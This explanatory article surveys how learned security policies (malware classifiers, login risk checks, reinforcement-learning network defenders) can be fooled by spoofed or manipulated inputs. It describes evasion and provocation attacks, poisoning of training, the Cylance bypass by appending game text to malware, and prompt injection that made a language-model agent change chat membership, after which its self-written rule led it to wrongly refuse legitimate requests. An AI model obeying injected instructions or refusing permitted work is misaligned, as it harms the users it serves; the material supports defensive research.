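# Robustness of learned security policies to spoofed or manipulated inputs

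## What does a learned security policy see, and what can an attacker change?

A learned security policy turns observations of a computer system into security decisions, such as blocking a file, demanding a second proof of identity at login or cutting a machine off from the network. Engineers train it on data or in simulation instead of writing it by hand. The policy is robust to the degree that its decisions stay right when somebody deliberately manipulates its inputs. Security differs from most uses of machine learning because the person who gains from a wrong decision also supplies part of the input. Malware authors write the files that a classifier examines, and intruders generate some of the traffic that a network monitor records. If changing one input is enough to change the decision in cases that matter, the policy has single-signal dependence, and an attacker who can fake that input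 controls the decision.

### Three decisions

Antivirus software has to judge a file before anyone opens it. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files and converted each into 2,568 numbers, called features. Some features record the file's size or errors from parsing it. Others describe the code signature, which uses certificates to vouch for a program's publisher, including the number of certificates, whether the publisher signed its own, and the time between the newest certificate and the program's recorded compile date. A trained classifier combines the features into one score, which is compared with a threshold to decide whether the file is malware. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless files, the classifier caught 94.48% of the malware that first appeared after the training period. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection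 tasks call for fewer than one false alarm per thousand harmless files, and a threshold that strict would let more malware through.

Even the classifier's training labels are only a reasonable proxy for whether a file is harmful, because they are based on other detectors' verdicts. The researchers labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared.

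A login risk check works with far fewer signals. In the design that *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (2023) describes, the service compares the circumstances of a login with the user's earlier logins and computes a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the service asks for a second factor in addition to the password, such as a code from a phone. The signals can include the IP address, the time of day, the round-trip time (how long a message takes to reach the user's device and come back) and the user agent string, a line of text in which the browser identifies itself. Some signals are much easier to spoof than others, where spoofing means falsifying a signal without changing the condition it should measure. For example, an attacker can send the victim's user agent string from any computer. *Is This Really You?* (2020), a study of login checks in deployed services, treats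 the IP address as harder to spoof than the browser, language, screen and login-time signals, and *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) found it to be the only signal that could be used on its own. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) found that the round-trip time, which can serve as a check on the IP address, has the potential to verify the region a login comes from.

The third decision is a series of choices made over minutes, each affecting what happens next. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained an agent to defend a small company network of eight machines against an intruder who already has a foothold. Every five seconds, the agent can isolate a machine, reboot it, record its activity in more detail, plant a decoy on it, or do nothing. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, a number that scores each step. In a typical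 scheme, given as an example in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), the agent loses 2 points when the attacker takes over a machine, loses 1 point for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for doing nothing. The small bonus matters because an agent with no reason to hold back could protect the network by switching it off.

### State and observation

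None of these policies has access to the state, the true condition of the system. Each receives an observation, the part of the state that its sensors happen to report. The standard model for making decisions in this position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which researchers write as a list of seven parts:

(S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ)

S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and R is the set of rewards. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each observation in a given state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The malware verdict and the login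 check are simpler because each involves one observation and one decision. In all three cases, spoofing changes the relationship between state and observation that O describes, so the policy receives a different observation while the state stays the same.

The agent that Du and Kiekintveld built shows how weak that link can be. For each machine, it receives the number of alerts since the last reading, whether a honeypot (a decoy service meant to attract intruders) is active, whether the machine is up, whether any trap has sprung, and the times of exploit attempts and of contacts with decoys. It does not receive whether the machine is compromised, whether the intruder has gained administrator rights, what the intruder just did, or what comes next. The agent has to infer all of this, so it carries a summary of earlier readings from step to step.

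The inference is hard even when every sensor reports accurately. In one intrusion that Du and Kiekintveld trace, the attacker breaks into a public web server and the agent receives just one new alert, which looks like the alert for any other malformed request the server received that morning. Later, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan indistinguishable from an attacker's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a remote session that overlaps with the intruder's. Every alert count combines the activity of attackers and ordinary users. The agent still learned something useful from these readings, and after three days of training its losses were about half those of two standard learning methods. But Du and Kiekintveld used scripted attackers and explicitly excluded attacks on the agent's learning and perception, so the result doesn't show how the agent would perform against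 an intruder who raises the alert count on purpose.

### Where the agents train

An agent that learns from its mistakes can't be allowed to make them on a working network, so most training happens in simulators. The most used are CybORG and the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions built on it. The second challenge has 13 hosts in three subnets, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the agent's whole observation is 52 bits, four per host. For comparison, Hicks and colleagues point out that a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state. Researchers still train agents on the early challenges; *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses the first two. The fourth challenge replaces the single defender with a team of agents in a larger enterprise network.

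Simulators also have gaps between their state and what an agent observes. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports that the fourth CAGE challenge silently discards any order to an agent that is still busy with its last one, and deducts a point if the discarded order was to restore a machine. The documented observation omits the single bit that shows whether an agent is busy. KEEP, one of the two defenders that others use for comparison, reads that bit through extra code. When the researchers switched this check off, with no attacker tampering with anything, KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points per episode from its normal level of about −191.

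Results about network defence agents come from the laboratory, whereas malware classifiers and login checks protect real users today. Rice and colleagues know of no production system whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Companies' automated responses are hand-written playbooks that isolate or rebuild a machine when a known signature appears. Du and Kiekintveld cite a success rate of only 66% when CybORG's creators moved policies from the simulator to a matching emulated network.

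### What the attacker wants and can do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's aims and abilities. The US standards institute's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by when they occur in the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker can manipulate inputs so that the policy treats a real attack as harmless (evasion) or so that the defence acts against harmless users or systems (provocation). Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) included both in one experiment in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*. Their agent defended a network of 100 machines and, unlike the agent with the alert counts, received a direct reading of whether each machine was compromised or clean. Without falsified readings, the best policy in one setup isolated four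 machines and kept 92 of the 100 in service. At each step, the attacker could report up to two compromised machines as clean, giving the agent a reason to leave them connected (evasion), and up to two clean machines as compromised, giving it a reason to cut them off (provocation). The researchers introduced these errors during training to make the agent learn a worse policy, but the same false readings could also mislead a policy that has already been trained.

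Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, identify three channels open to attack: the rewards, the observations and the commands that carry out the agent's actions. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), who built the FARLAND training framework at the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, argue that direct tampering with observations or rewards is unrealistic in network defence, because encryption and similar measures can protect logs and traffic records. They consider indirect manipulation the more serious threat. The attacker leaves the sensors alone and performs ordinary-looking actions, such as file transfers, on compromised machines, so that accurate sensors give a misleading picture. In their test on a ten-machine network, an attacker who mixed in such actions during training stole the target data most of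 the time, and the agent never learned a suitable policy.

The objection holds for records that pass through protected equipment. It is weaker for what a compromised machine reports about itself, because cryptography can show that nobody altered a log entry after the machine wrote it, but not that the entry was true to begin with. The attackers in FARLAND can replace any program on a machine they have taken over.

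*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) argues that security features differ in how hard they are to change, and that a feature may be hard to increase but easy to decrease. Much research on adversarial examples instead limits the attacker to a small total change across all inputs, as if every input were equally easy to move up or down. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues observe in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) that some software features can only change in one direction, because an attacker can add a function call to a program but may break the program by removing one. Alert counts also seem easier to raise than to lower, since a few noisy requests will raise them, while lowering them requires the intruder to work more quietly or silence a sensor. If so, a policy that isolates machines based on alert counts alone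 is easier to trigger than to evade.

Researchers disagree most about how much the attacker knows. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) ask whether the attacker has access to the training data, knows the features, knows the trained model, and can submit inputs and learn the verdicts. They judge that the most realistic attacker guesses some of the features but has no access to the training data, the model or the verdicts. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, because they hold that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Such an attacker is close to what the field calls an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the manipulation against it.

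For policies that act without a human, the pessimistic assumption looks like the better one. The argument that attackers get no feedback depends on alerts being readable only by administrators. Apruzzese and colleagues make an exception for detectors that block traffic automatically, since an attacker can check which connections get through, and that exception covers an agent that isolates machines. They make another for commercial products, which a determined attacker can buy and probe in private.

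The last part of the threat model is when the attack happens. Poisoning attacks corrupt what the policy learns during training. They can do great damage, but the attacker needs some way to influence the training data. That is unlikely with a vendor's finished product and more plausible where an organisation keeps retraining on its own traffic. Attacks during use don't require this influence, so Apruzzese and colleagues consider them harder to prevent.

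### Changing the number and changing the thing

Many published attacks directly edit the numbers that go into the model, which real attackers can rarely do. For example, if a detector uses the duration of network connections, a researcher can run a feature-space attack by overwriting the duration with a larger value. An intruder would need a problem-space attack, which in this case means rewriting the malware to pause between messages so that its connections actually last longer. Apruzzese and colleagues count attacks that exist only in feature space among the least realistic, because the attacker would have to control the component that computes the features. Careless edits to the features can also produce impossible traffic, such as a packet larger than the protocol allows.

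Pierazzi and colleagues worked out how changes to a real object relate to changes in its features. A feature mapping turns the object, such as an Android app, into a row of numbers *x*. The attacker wants to add a change *δ* that moves the row across the decision threshold, but usually can't work backwards from *x* + *δ* to an app with exactly those features. The attacker must instead modify the app, which must still do its harmful work, look plausible to a human analyst and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. Meeting those conditions also changes other features, which the researchers call side-effect features, *η*, so the model receives *x* + *δ* + *η*. The side effects may help the attacker or expose the attack, and in software they are usually impossible to compute in advance.

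This makes real attacks harder but not rare. The same researchers cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanted them into malicious ones, choosing pieces whose features the classifier associated with harmless software. On a collection of about 170,000 apps, they evaded DREBIN, a well-known Android malware classifier, in only minutes per app. Some features are much easier to manipulate. The researchers also mention a PDF malware detector that relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, even though these have nothing to do with whether the file is malicious.

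They also proved that a real-world attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the corresponding limits, but a feature-space attack does not guarantee a real-world one. An edit to the numbers that changes the decision therefore shows only a possible weakness until someone produces a working file or traffic flow with those numbers. A robustness certificate, which is a proof that no permitted edit can change the decision, does apply to real files and traffic, as long as the permitted edits cover every change a real attacker could cause, including side effects.

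## How does faking one signal take over a policy's decisions?

How much one false reading matters depends on how the policy combines its signals. The simplest method is to add them up and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose a policy watches a machine through four signals: alerts, failed logins, outgoing traffic and changes to system files. Each signal runs from 0 (quiet) to 1 (highly suspicious). The policy multiplies each signal *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results, and isolates the machine if the score is at least 0.5:

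score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Policy A gives alerts a weight of 0.90 and the other three signals weights of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. Policy B gives each of the four signals a weight of 0.25. A compromised machine reads 0.8 on every signal and a harmless one reads 0.1, so both policies score the compromised machine at 0.80 and the harmless one at 0.10. Both decide correctly, and a test on unmanipulated readings like these would not distinguish them.

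### Faking one signal, then two

If the intruder suppresses the alerts on the compromised machine, that signal falls to 0 while the other three stay at 0.8. Policy A's score drops to 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the machine stays connected. Policy B's score drops only to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, so B still isolates the machine. If the attacker instead provokes alerts on the harmless machine until that signal reaches 1, policy A's score rises to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.91, and A isolates the machine. Policy B's score reaches only 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, so B leaves it connected.

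Policy B fails once the attacker fakes two signals. With alerts and failed logins both at 0, the compromised machine scores 0.40 and B does not isolate it. With both at 1, the harmless machine scores 0.55 and B isolates it.

| Machine and manipulation | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised, honest readings | 0.80, isolate | 0.80, isolate |
| Compromised, one signal suppressed | 0.08, leave | 0.60, isolate |
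| Compromised, two signals suppressed | 0.048, leave | 0.40, leave |
| Harmless, honest readings | 0.10, leave | 0.10, leave |
| Harmless, one signal raised | 0.91, isolate | 0.325, leave |
| Harmless, two signals raised | 0.946, isolate | 0.55, isolate |

The attacker can fool policy A with less extreme values. Lowering alerts below about 0.47 on the compromised machine stops A from isolating it, and raising them to 0.55 on the harmless machine makes A isolate it. The other three signals together can add at most 0.10 to A's score, so A never isolates a machine with alerts below 0.44 and always isolates one with alerts above 0.56, whatever the other signals are.

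Policy B's resistance to a single fake is also limited, because it depends on the values of the honest signals. A quieter intruder whose machine reads 0.6 on every signal scores 0.60 without any faking, and suppressing one signal lowers the score to 0.45. A busy but harmless server that reads 0.4 on every signal scores 0.40, and setting one signal to 1 raises the score to 0.55. The number of signals an attacker has to fake therefore depends on the weights and on how far the honest score is from the threshold.

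An attacker can sometimes fake several signals with one action. Running a password-guessing script against the harmless server raises both its failed logins and its alerts. If both reach 1, policy B isolates the server at 0.55, even though the attacker never got in. The logs are accurate, since the failed logins really happened, but they make the server look compromised.

### Small changes that work on every connection

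An attacker can also use a dense attack, which changes many signals by a little. Suppressing only the alerts is a sparse attack, because it changes a few signals by a lot. If all four readings on the compromised machine fall from 0.8 to 0.49, both policies score it at 0.49 and neither isolates it. Policy B's equal weights give it no advantage against a uniform shift, because each policy's weights add up to 1.

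Two studies show how much small input changes can affect an intrusion detector's decisions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to label network connections as benign or malicious. They used CICIDS2018, a public dataset of labelled traffic that describes each connection with 76 features. The detector labelled 99.78% of the test connections correctly. They then looked for a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that an attacker computes once and applies to every malicious connection.

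The procedure starts with a perturbation of zero and updates it using a sample of about 600 connections. Whenever the current perturbation fails to flip the detector's classification of a connection, the procedure calculates a small adjustment that would push that connection towards "benign", adds it to the perturbation, and trims the total to a fixed limit. The strongest version also favours perturbations that affect the detector's output more than the original connection does.

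To keep the altered connections consistent, the researchers let their attack directly change only five features: the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and the duration. They recalculated eight others, such as packets per second, to match, and left the remaining 63 alone. These rules cut one standard attack's performance by more than 50%. Even so, when the researchers' attack could move each feature by 3% of its range, the detector missed about 90% of malicious connections, and its overall accuracy fell to about 65%. With a simpler version of the universal attack, the share of malicious connections missed levelled off at about 40%.

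A follow-up study, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked for changes that move connections well past the detector's decision boundary, so that the same changes also push similar connections across it. It limited the combined size of the changes rather than the change to each feature, so its limits are not comparable with those of the earlier study. At a limit of 0.09, the detector missed 72% of malicious connections. The researchers then estimated which features most influenced the verdict and shifted more of the change to them. Concentrating on the top three gave the best overall results, with a gain of about 10% at small limits. The detector's weak points were concentrated in a few features, although no single signal dominated it as one does policy A.

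The follow-up also covered two other datasets, where the miss rate reached about 43% and 78%. It included three detectors with different designs. Perturbations computed on one detector worked to some extent on the others, so an attacker might be able to compute them on a home-made copy of the target.

Neither study shows that the attack works in real traffic, because the researchers edited rows of a dataset rather than sending packets. In the main experiments, the attacker also had full access to the detector. Both studies point out that an intruder can pad packets, send extra ones or slow a connection down. However, two of the five adjustable features describe traffic coming back from the other end. An attacker who controls both an infected machine and the server it reports to can shape traffic in both directions, but one attacking another organisation's server can only influence its replies.

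The limits are also less strict than they sound, because the researchers rescaled each feature using its smallest and largest values in the data. If the largest connection was huge, a 3% shift can add a very large number of packets to a short one. The rules keep each value within the dataset's range, but they do not ensure that the altered connection still achieves the attacker's goal.

Although the detectors were trained with reinforcement learning, these results concern single decisions. In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues drew each connection at random, so the detector's decision on one connection did not affect which came next. They also set the discount factor to 0.001, so future rewards counted for almost nothing. The detector was in effect a classifier, and the studies provide little evidence about agents whose actions change the network they defend.

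### What a sequence of decisions adds

An attacker can choose when to deceive an agent that acts every few seconds. If policy A checked a machine every five seconds, an intruder who needed ten seconds to copy a password file would have to suppress the alerts for only two or three readings, and the rest of the record could be accurate. Researchers have developed attacks of this kind against game-playing agents, including one that identifies the few most vulnerable steps and falsifies only those, and another that uses a series of false observations to lead the agent step by step into a situation the attacker has chosen.

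Timing also matters because a defender can take only a limited number of actions at once. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018), the agent defends a simulated network of 32 machines and can isolate or reconnect only one per step. A false report may therefore lead the agent to use its step isolating a clean machine, so that the network loses that machine and the intruder gains a step in which to spread.

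Defenders that act quickly leave intruders less time, but they act on fewer readings, so an attacker has less to fake. In *OpenSec* (2026), a test of language models that respond to security incidents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acted to contain the attack at step 4, before the attacker had started moving between machines, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting. *OpenSec* also warns that attackers will exploit overeager responders through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads. For example, a malicious file could contain text written to make the responder shut down something harmless.

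Repeated false alarms also do damage. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" adversary who keeps setting off intrusion alarms without doing any other harm. The adversary may want administrators to ignore the alarms or switch them off before a different attack begins. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes two programs, Stick and Snot, that automated the production of false alarms. They read the published detection rules of Snort, a free intrusion detection system, and sent packets that matched them.

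The alarms can also hide an attack already under way. *RADAMS* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who repeatedly tries to open a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The operators are occupied with the login alerts and respond too late to the temperature alerts. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, analysts who face a steady stream of low-value alerts start to skim by severity or write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts. Capable attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

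All of this evidence concerns human attention. False alarms don't tire a trained policy, so policy A would isolate the thousandth harmless machine as readily as the first. But after enough wrongful isolations, the people running the policy may raise its threshold or turn it off. If they retrain it on records that label the alarms as false, it may learn to give the faked signal less weight. That would help against further provocation, but it would also make the policy more likely to miss a real attack that shows up mainly in that signal.

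The agent's actions also change what it observes next, so a single false reading can affect many later observations that nobody has falsified. The agent that Du and Kiekintveld trained can record a machine's activity in more detail or plant a decoy on it, so a burst of false alerts on one machine may lead the agent to watch that machine most closely instead of the one the intruder is using. If the agent isolates a harmless machine, the machine's normal traffic stops, which removes some of the evidence that the decision was wrong.

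An attacker who can rehearse against a fixed policy can exploit these weaknesses without faking any signal directly. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan attacks on simulated networks. A second model turned each plan into a program, which ran against a trained defender, and the result fed back into the planner's training. Four defenders from the fourth CAGE challenge scored an average of 628% worse than they had against the standard scripted attacker. One of them fell from about −202 to −2,084. In a second simulator, the planner found a way to avoid decoys by giving up on machines where attacks kept failing.

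Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each defender, using thousands of recorded episodes. Few intruders could practise that much against a real company's defences, though an attacker with a copy of a commercial product could. The experiment shows how badly defenders trained against one scripted opponent can do against a different opponent, but it does not measure how much of the loss came from misleading observations.

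### False readings while the agent learns

Some of the earliest experiments on network defence agents corrupted the agents' training. In a 2018 study, the agent received 80 bits at each step, showing whether each of 32 machines was compromised and whether each of 48 links was up. It had to protect a critical server and keep as many other machines as possible uncompromised and connected to that server. Without interference, agents trained with two standard learning methods preserved 21 and 20 machines.

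The attacker could change two bits per step, reporting one clean machine as compromised and one compromised machine as clean. To choose them, the attacker used the agent's own estimates. One of the two learning methods estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* when the network appears to be in state *s*. If the agent is about to take its best-known action *a*′ in state *s*′, the attacker looks for the false readings *δ* that make this action look as bad as possible:

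choose *δ* to minimise *Q*(*s*′ + *δ*, *a*′)

The agent then tends to take a different action, and it learns from the result as if the readings had been true. When the attacker could choose any machines, this attack cut the average number preserved to 3.3 and 4.9. Restricting the attacker to two fixed machines for each kind of error weakened the attack, but the agents still preserved less than half as many machines as they did without an attack. The attack also remained effective when the attacker falsified readings only in the first three steps of each training episode. By comparison, reversing the sign of 5% of the rewards delayed learning, but the agent still found the best actions.

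In 2019, Han and colleagues moved to the network of 100 machines and gave the attacker less information. The attacker could map only a third or a half of the network and had no access to the defender's model, so it trained a substitute agent on the visible part and used that agent's estimates to choose the false readings. In the strongest version, the attacker saw about half the network and could falsify up to four readings per step, drawn from a list of ten machines. The defender then lost its critical server in almost 100% of runs. A countermeasure that tried to work out and reverse the false readings brought this below 30% on average but made training much slower.

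Which readings the attacker falsified mattered more than how many. Random errors did much less harm, and the attacker's calculations kept selecting the same few machines. With one list of machines, two false readings per step did more damage than four, probably because the attacker could spread them over more training steps. So an agent can depend heavily on a few readings even when it receives well over a hundred, and an attacker can find out which ones without seeing the agent.

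It is much less clear that anyone could do this on a real network. In both experiments, the researchers changed the bits directly and did not try to produce the false readings through traffic or malware. Software on a compromised machine might well make it look clean by silencing the local sensor. To make a chosen clean machine look compromised, the attacker would have to stage suspicious activity around it. The attacker would also have to keep producing false readings throughout training, which is possible only if the agent keeps learning on the live network, as the 2018 study assumes.

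### Producing the reading instead of editing it

The deceptive attacker in the FARLAND framework misleads the defender through ordinary-looking actions on compromised machines, without editing any bits. In the method Molina-Markham and colleagues propose, the attacker first calculates a target observation, *ô*, that would push the agent's policy furthest in the attacker's favour. It then estimates the probability *p*(*x* | *ô*) to find the actions *x* most likely to produce that observation.

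The defender in their example observes counts of events on each machine, such as file transfers, remote logins, web requests, scans and failed requests. The attacker can raise these counts by sending ordinary files between compromised machines. It can also replace real programs with fake ones, so that a user's request fails and the defender observes the failure. The defender makes mistakes because the events no longer have the causes it learned to associate with them in training, as with the failed logins that make policy B isolate a healthy server.

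The defender could isolate a machine or move it into a honey network, a fake network where an attacker can do no harm. The defender received a larger reward for trapping the attacker than for isolating the machine. Against a conventional attacker, a defender trained with one learning algorithm and well-chosen settings learned to let the attacker steal fake data from the honey network. The deceptive attacker usually got the real data from a defender trained with the same algorithm and settings.

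Of the attacks on network defence agents described here, this one comes closest to being feasible in real traffic, because compromised machines can perform every action it uses. But the evidence for it is thin. The defender was fragile even without deception, and with a different algorithm and settings it let the intruder steal the real data in most episodes. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one small network with one algorithm, and they left a full study of the two-step method to later work. Training took roughly 120,000 episodes, far more intrusions than a real network would have. An attacker would need only one intrusion to mislead a policy that was already trained, but the researchers did not test this.

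### Security rules written from real attacks

Language model agents offer a newer way to influence what a defence learns. These agents carry out office tasks with tools such as email and chat, and some have a defence that writes its own security rules from experience. Noor and Jiang (2026) studied one such defence, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. After each task, a language model judge reviews what the agent did. If the judge finds the episode harmful, SED writes a general rule against that kind of behaviour, stores it and applies it to later tasks.

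Noor and Jiang tried to deceive the judge by placing false records in the material that the agent's tools returned, such as fake audit logs and system notices claiming that a harmful action had succeeded. The judge was not fooled in any of the 10 cases, and it correctly recognised real harmful actions in comparison cases. The researchers attribute this to the judge relying on the actions the agent took and giving little credence to unsupported claims in the text. In terms of the four-signal example, the judge gave a weight close to zero to a signal that the attacker can write freely.

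A real harmful episode worked where the forgeries failed. The researchers used a prompt injection to make the agent change the membership of a private chat channel without authorisation. The judge correctly marked the episode as harmful, but the rule SED wrote was often too broad, treating all membership changes as dangerous instead of only those from an untrusted source. Before the episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation requests across ten runs. Afterwards it completed 18 (36%), and every run included at least one wrongful refusal. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the original attack failed in all 60 further attempts.

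This is provocation through the defence's own memory. Counting blocked attacks would not reveal the problem, because the defence still blocks the attack it learned from. One episode was enough to cause the effect, and further episodes did not broaden the rule. As the agent handled harmless tasks, its success on legitimate requests recovered to between 60% and 65%, but the rule stayed in memory. The size of the effect varied, with a second set of ten runs giving 52% instead of 36%.

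The attack is more practical than editing a feature table, since the attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it. But it works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three other models tested, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. The tests also covered only one defence in a simulated workplace and mainly targeted one type of request. The same kind of rule can also arise without an attacker, because the judge marked some legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

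Narrower rules solved part of the problem. The researchers tested each proposed rule on legitimate requests before storing it, and had SED rewrite any rule that blocked them. This raised success from 52% to 88% with one agent and from 44% to 60% with another. Some refusals remained even though the rule contained the right exception, because the agent still turned down legitimate requests that closely resembled the attack.

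## What has happened to security systems in use?

Criminals and researchers have also manipulated the inputs of security products that organisations depend on. This evidence is less complete than the experimental results because much of it comes from vendors, who explain how an attack worked but seldom publish how often it succeeded. This section covers both learned policies and products that follow human-written rules, because an attacker can exploit a trusted signal in either.

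### Valid signatures on malicious files

A certificate authority, the company that issues a code-signing certificate, is supposed to check the holder's identity. A valid signature does not show that the program is harmless, but security products often treat a file as less suspicious if it has one.

LockerGoga, a strain of ransomware that appeared in early 2019, carried a signature from a trusted authority. Its operators broke into industrial companies, encrypted their data and demanded payment. According to Microsoft, its antivirus software sends a description of each new threat to a cloud service, where a set of trained classifiers scores it. The description includes whether the file has such a signature, so a widely used learned policy did take this signal into account. Microsoft does not explain how LockerGoga's makers got their certificate, but in many similar cases attackers had impersonated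 registered businesses.

Microsoft responded by adding monotonic models, classifiers that ignore signatures and other signs that a file is harmless. It reports that they catch attacks it would otherwise have missed, which implies that harmless-looking features were enough to get some malware past the ordinary classifiers. But Microsoft does not give detection figures for LockerGoga or describe a LockerGoga infection that its antivirus missed.

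By 2025, criminals could buy signatures as a service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that signed other criminals' malware for thousands of dollars and served higher-paying customers first. The certificates came from Microsoft's own signing service, which checks each applicant's identity, and the group very likely passed this check with stolen American and Canadian identities. It created more than a thousand certificates, each valid for only 72 hours. Customers at first uploaded their files to a website, but from February 2026 they received access to a ready-made virtual machine that signed the files. Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the service in May 2026.

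One customer, which Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, had the group sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams. It then bought advertisements that directed people who searched for Teams to fraudulent download pages. The installers set up a backdoor called Oyster, and in some cases the attackers then deployed ransomware. The signatures were cryptographically valid, but the publisher's identity behind them was false.

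There is strong evidence that this trade existed, but it is less clear how much the signatures changed any classifier's verdict. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) states that signed malware was more likely to run or pass security checks, and customers paid thousands of dollars, so they presumably thought the signatures were useful. However, *Exposing Fox Tempest* does not compare detection rates for the same malware with and without a signature. The fake installers also had to convince the people who downloaded them, so some of the benefit may have come from fooling users rather than software.

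In April 2026, an attacker broke into DigiCert, a large certificate authority, and obtained certificates. *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (Help Net Security, 2026) draws on DigiCert's incident report. The attacker sent DigiCert's support staff a malicious file over chat, disguised as a customer's screenshot. This gave the attacker access to two support computers, and through them to the codes that customers use to collect certificates they have already ordered. DigiCert contained the first computer within 24 hours but took almost two weeks to notice that the second was compromised, because the security software that should have been monitoring it was not installed.

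DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker. Outsiders who had found 11 of those on malware reported them to DigiCert, which identified the other 16 itself. Somebody had used the stolen certificates to sign Zhong Stealer, a malware family linked to cryptocurrency theft. DigiCert admitted it was lucky a security researcher had reported the misuse, because the report helped it find the second computer.

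Microsoft's response to the theft also caused harm. On April 30, it updated Defender, its antivirus product, to detect the compromised certificates. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that the new detection was too broad and flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates, which computers rely on to trust all its other certificates. Defender removed them from some Windows machines, and some organisations took the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems. Hanspal (2026), in DigiCert's statement *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, attributes the false alarms to an error in Microsoft's detection logic and treats the misissued certificates as a separate event.

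The false alarms had the same effect as provocation, though nobody appears to have intended them. They also show a drawback of abruptly withdrawing trust from a signal that many legitimate programs share.

### Text from a game makes malware look harmless

The best-documented failure of a learned security product concerns Cylance, an antivirus program owned by BlackBerry. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian security company Skylight Cyber, describes how its researchers reverse-engineered the product. Cylance converted each program into 7,000 features, and a neural network combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The researchers could run the scoring component on their own computer, so they could test unlimited files without the vendor noticing.

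Many of the features depended on which strings, or runs of text, appeared in the file. The researchers realised that text is easy to add to a program, while other properties, such as its number of sections, are much harder to change. They also found a list of exceptions covering a few dozen families of programs, including a popular online game. If a file was similar enough to one of these, the list overrode the neural network's classification.

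Imitating the game closely enough to qualify for the exception looked impractical, because the comparison used thousands of features. Skylight's researchers guessed instead that Cylance had later retrained the neural network to recognise the game as harmless, which had biased it towards the game's text. This remains a guess, but when they copied the text onto the end of a version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, its score rose from −852 to 999. The added text did not change what the tool did.

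The same text worked on all ten leading malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The researchers also ran modified files on machines protected by Cylance to check that no other part of the product stopped them, so this was a problem-space attack.

BlackBerry (2019), the vendor, accepted that there was a flaw but replied that it was "not a universal bypass" and affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability notice from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in BlackBerry's internal tests and about 85% of the time in the researchers' attack. The center points out that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

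BlackBerry fixed its cloud-based scoring within three days and promised an update for customers' computers. It described three changes: the product would check for manipulated features, the model would detect when some features carried too much weight, and BlackBerry would remove the features easiest to tamper with. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) adds that the company asked SE Labs, an outside testing firm, to check the fix. In September, however, Skylight found that the attack still worked on the home edition. Skylight had no access to the business edition, so it could not confirm the fix there.

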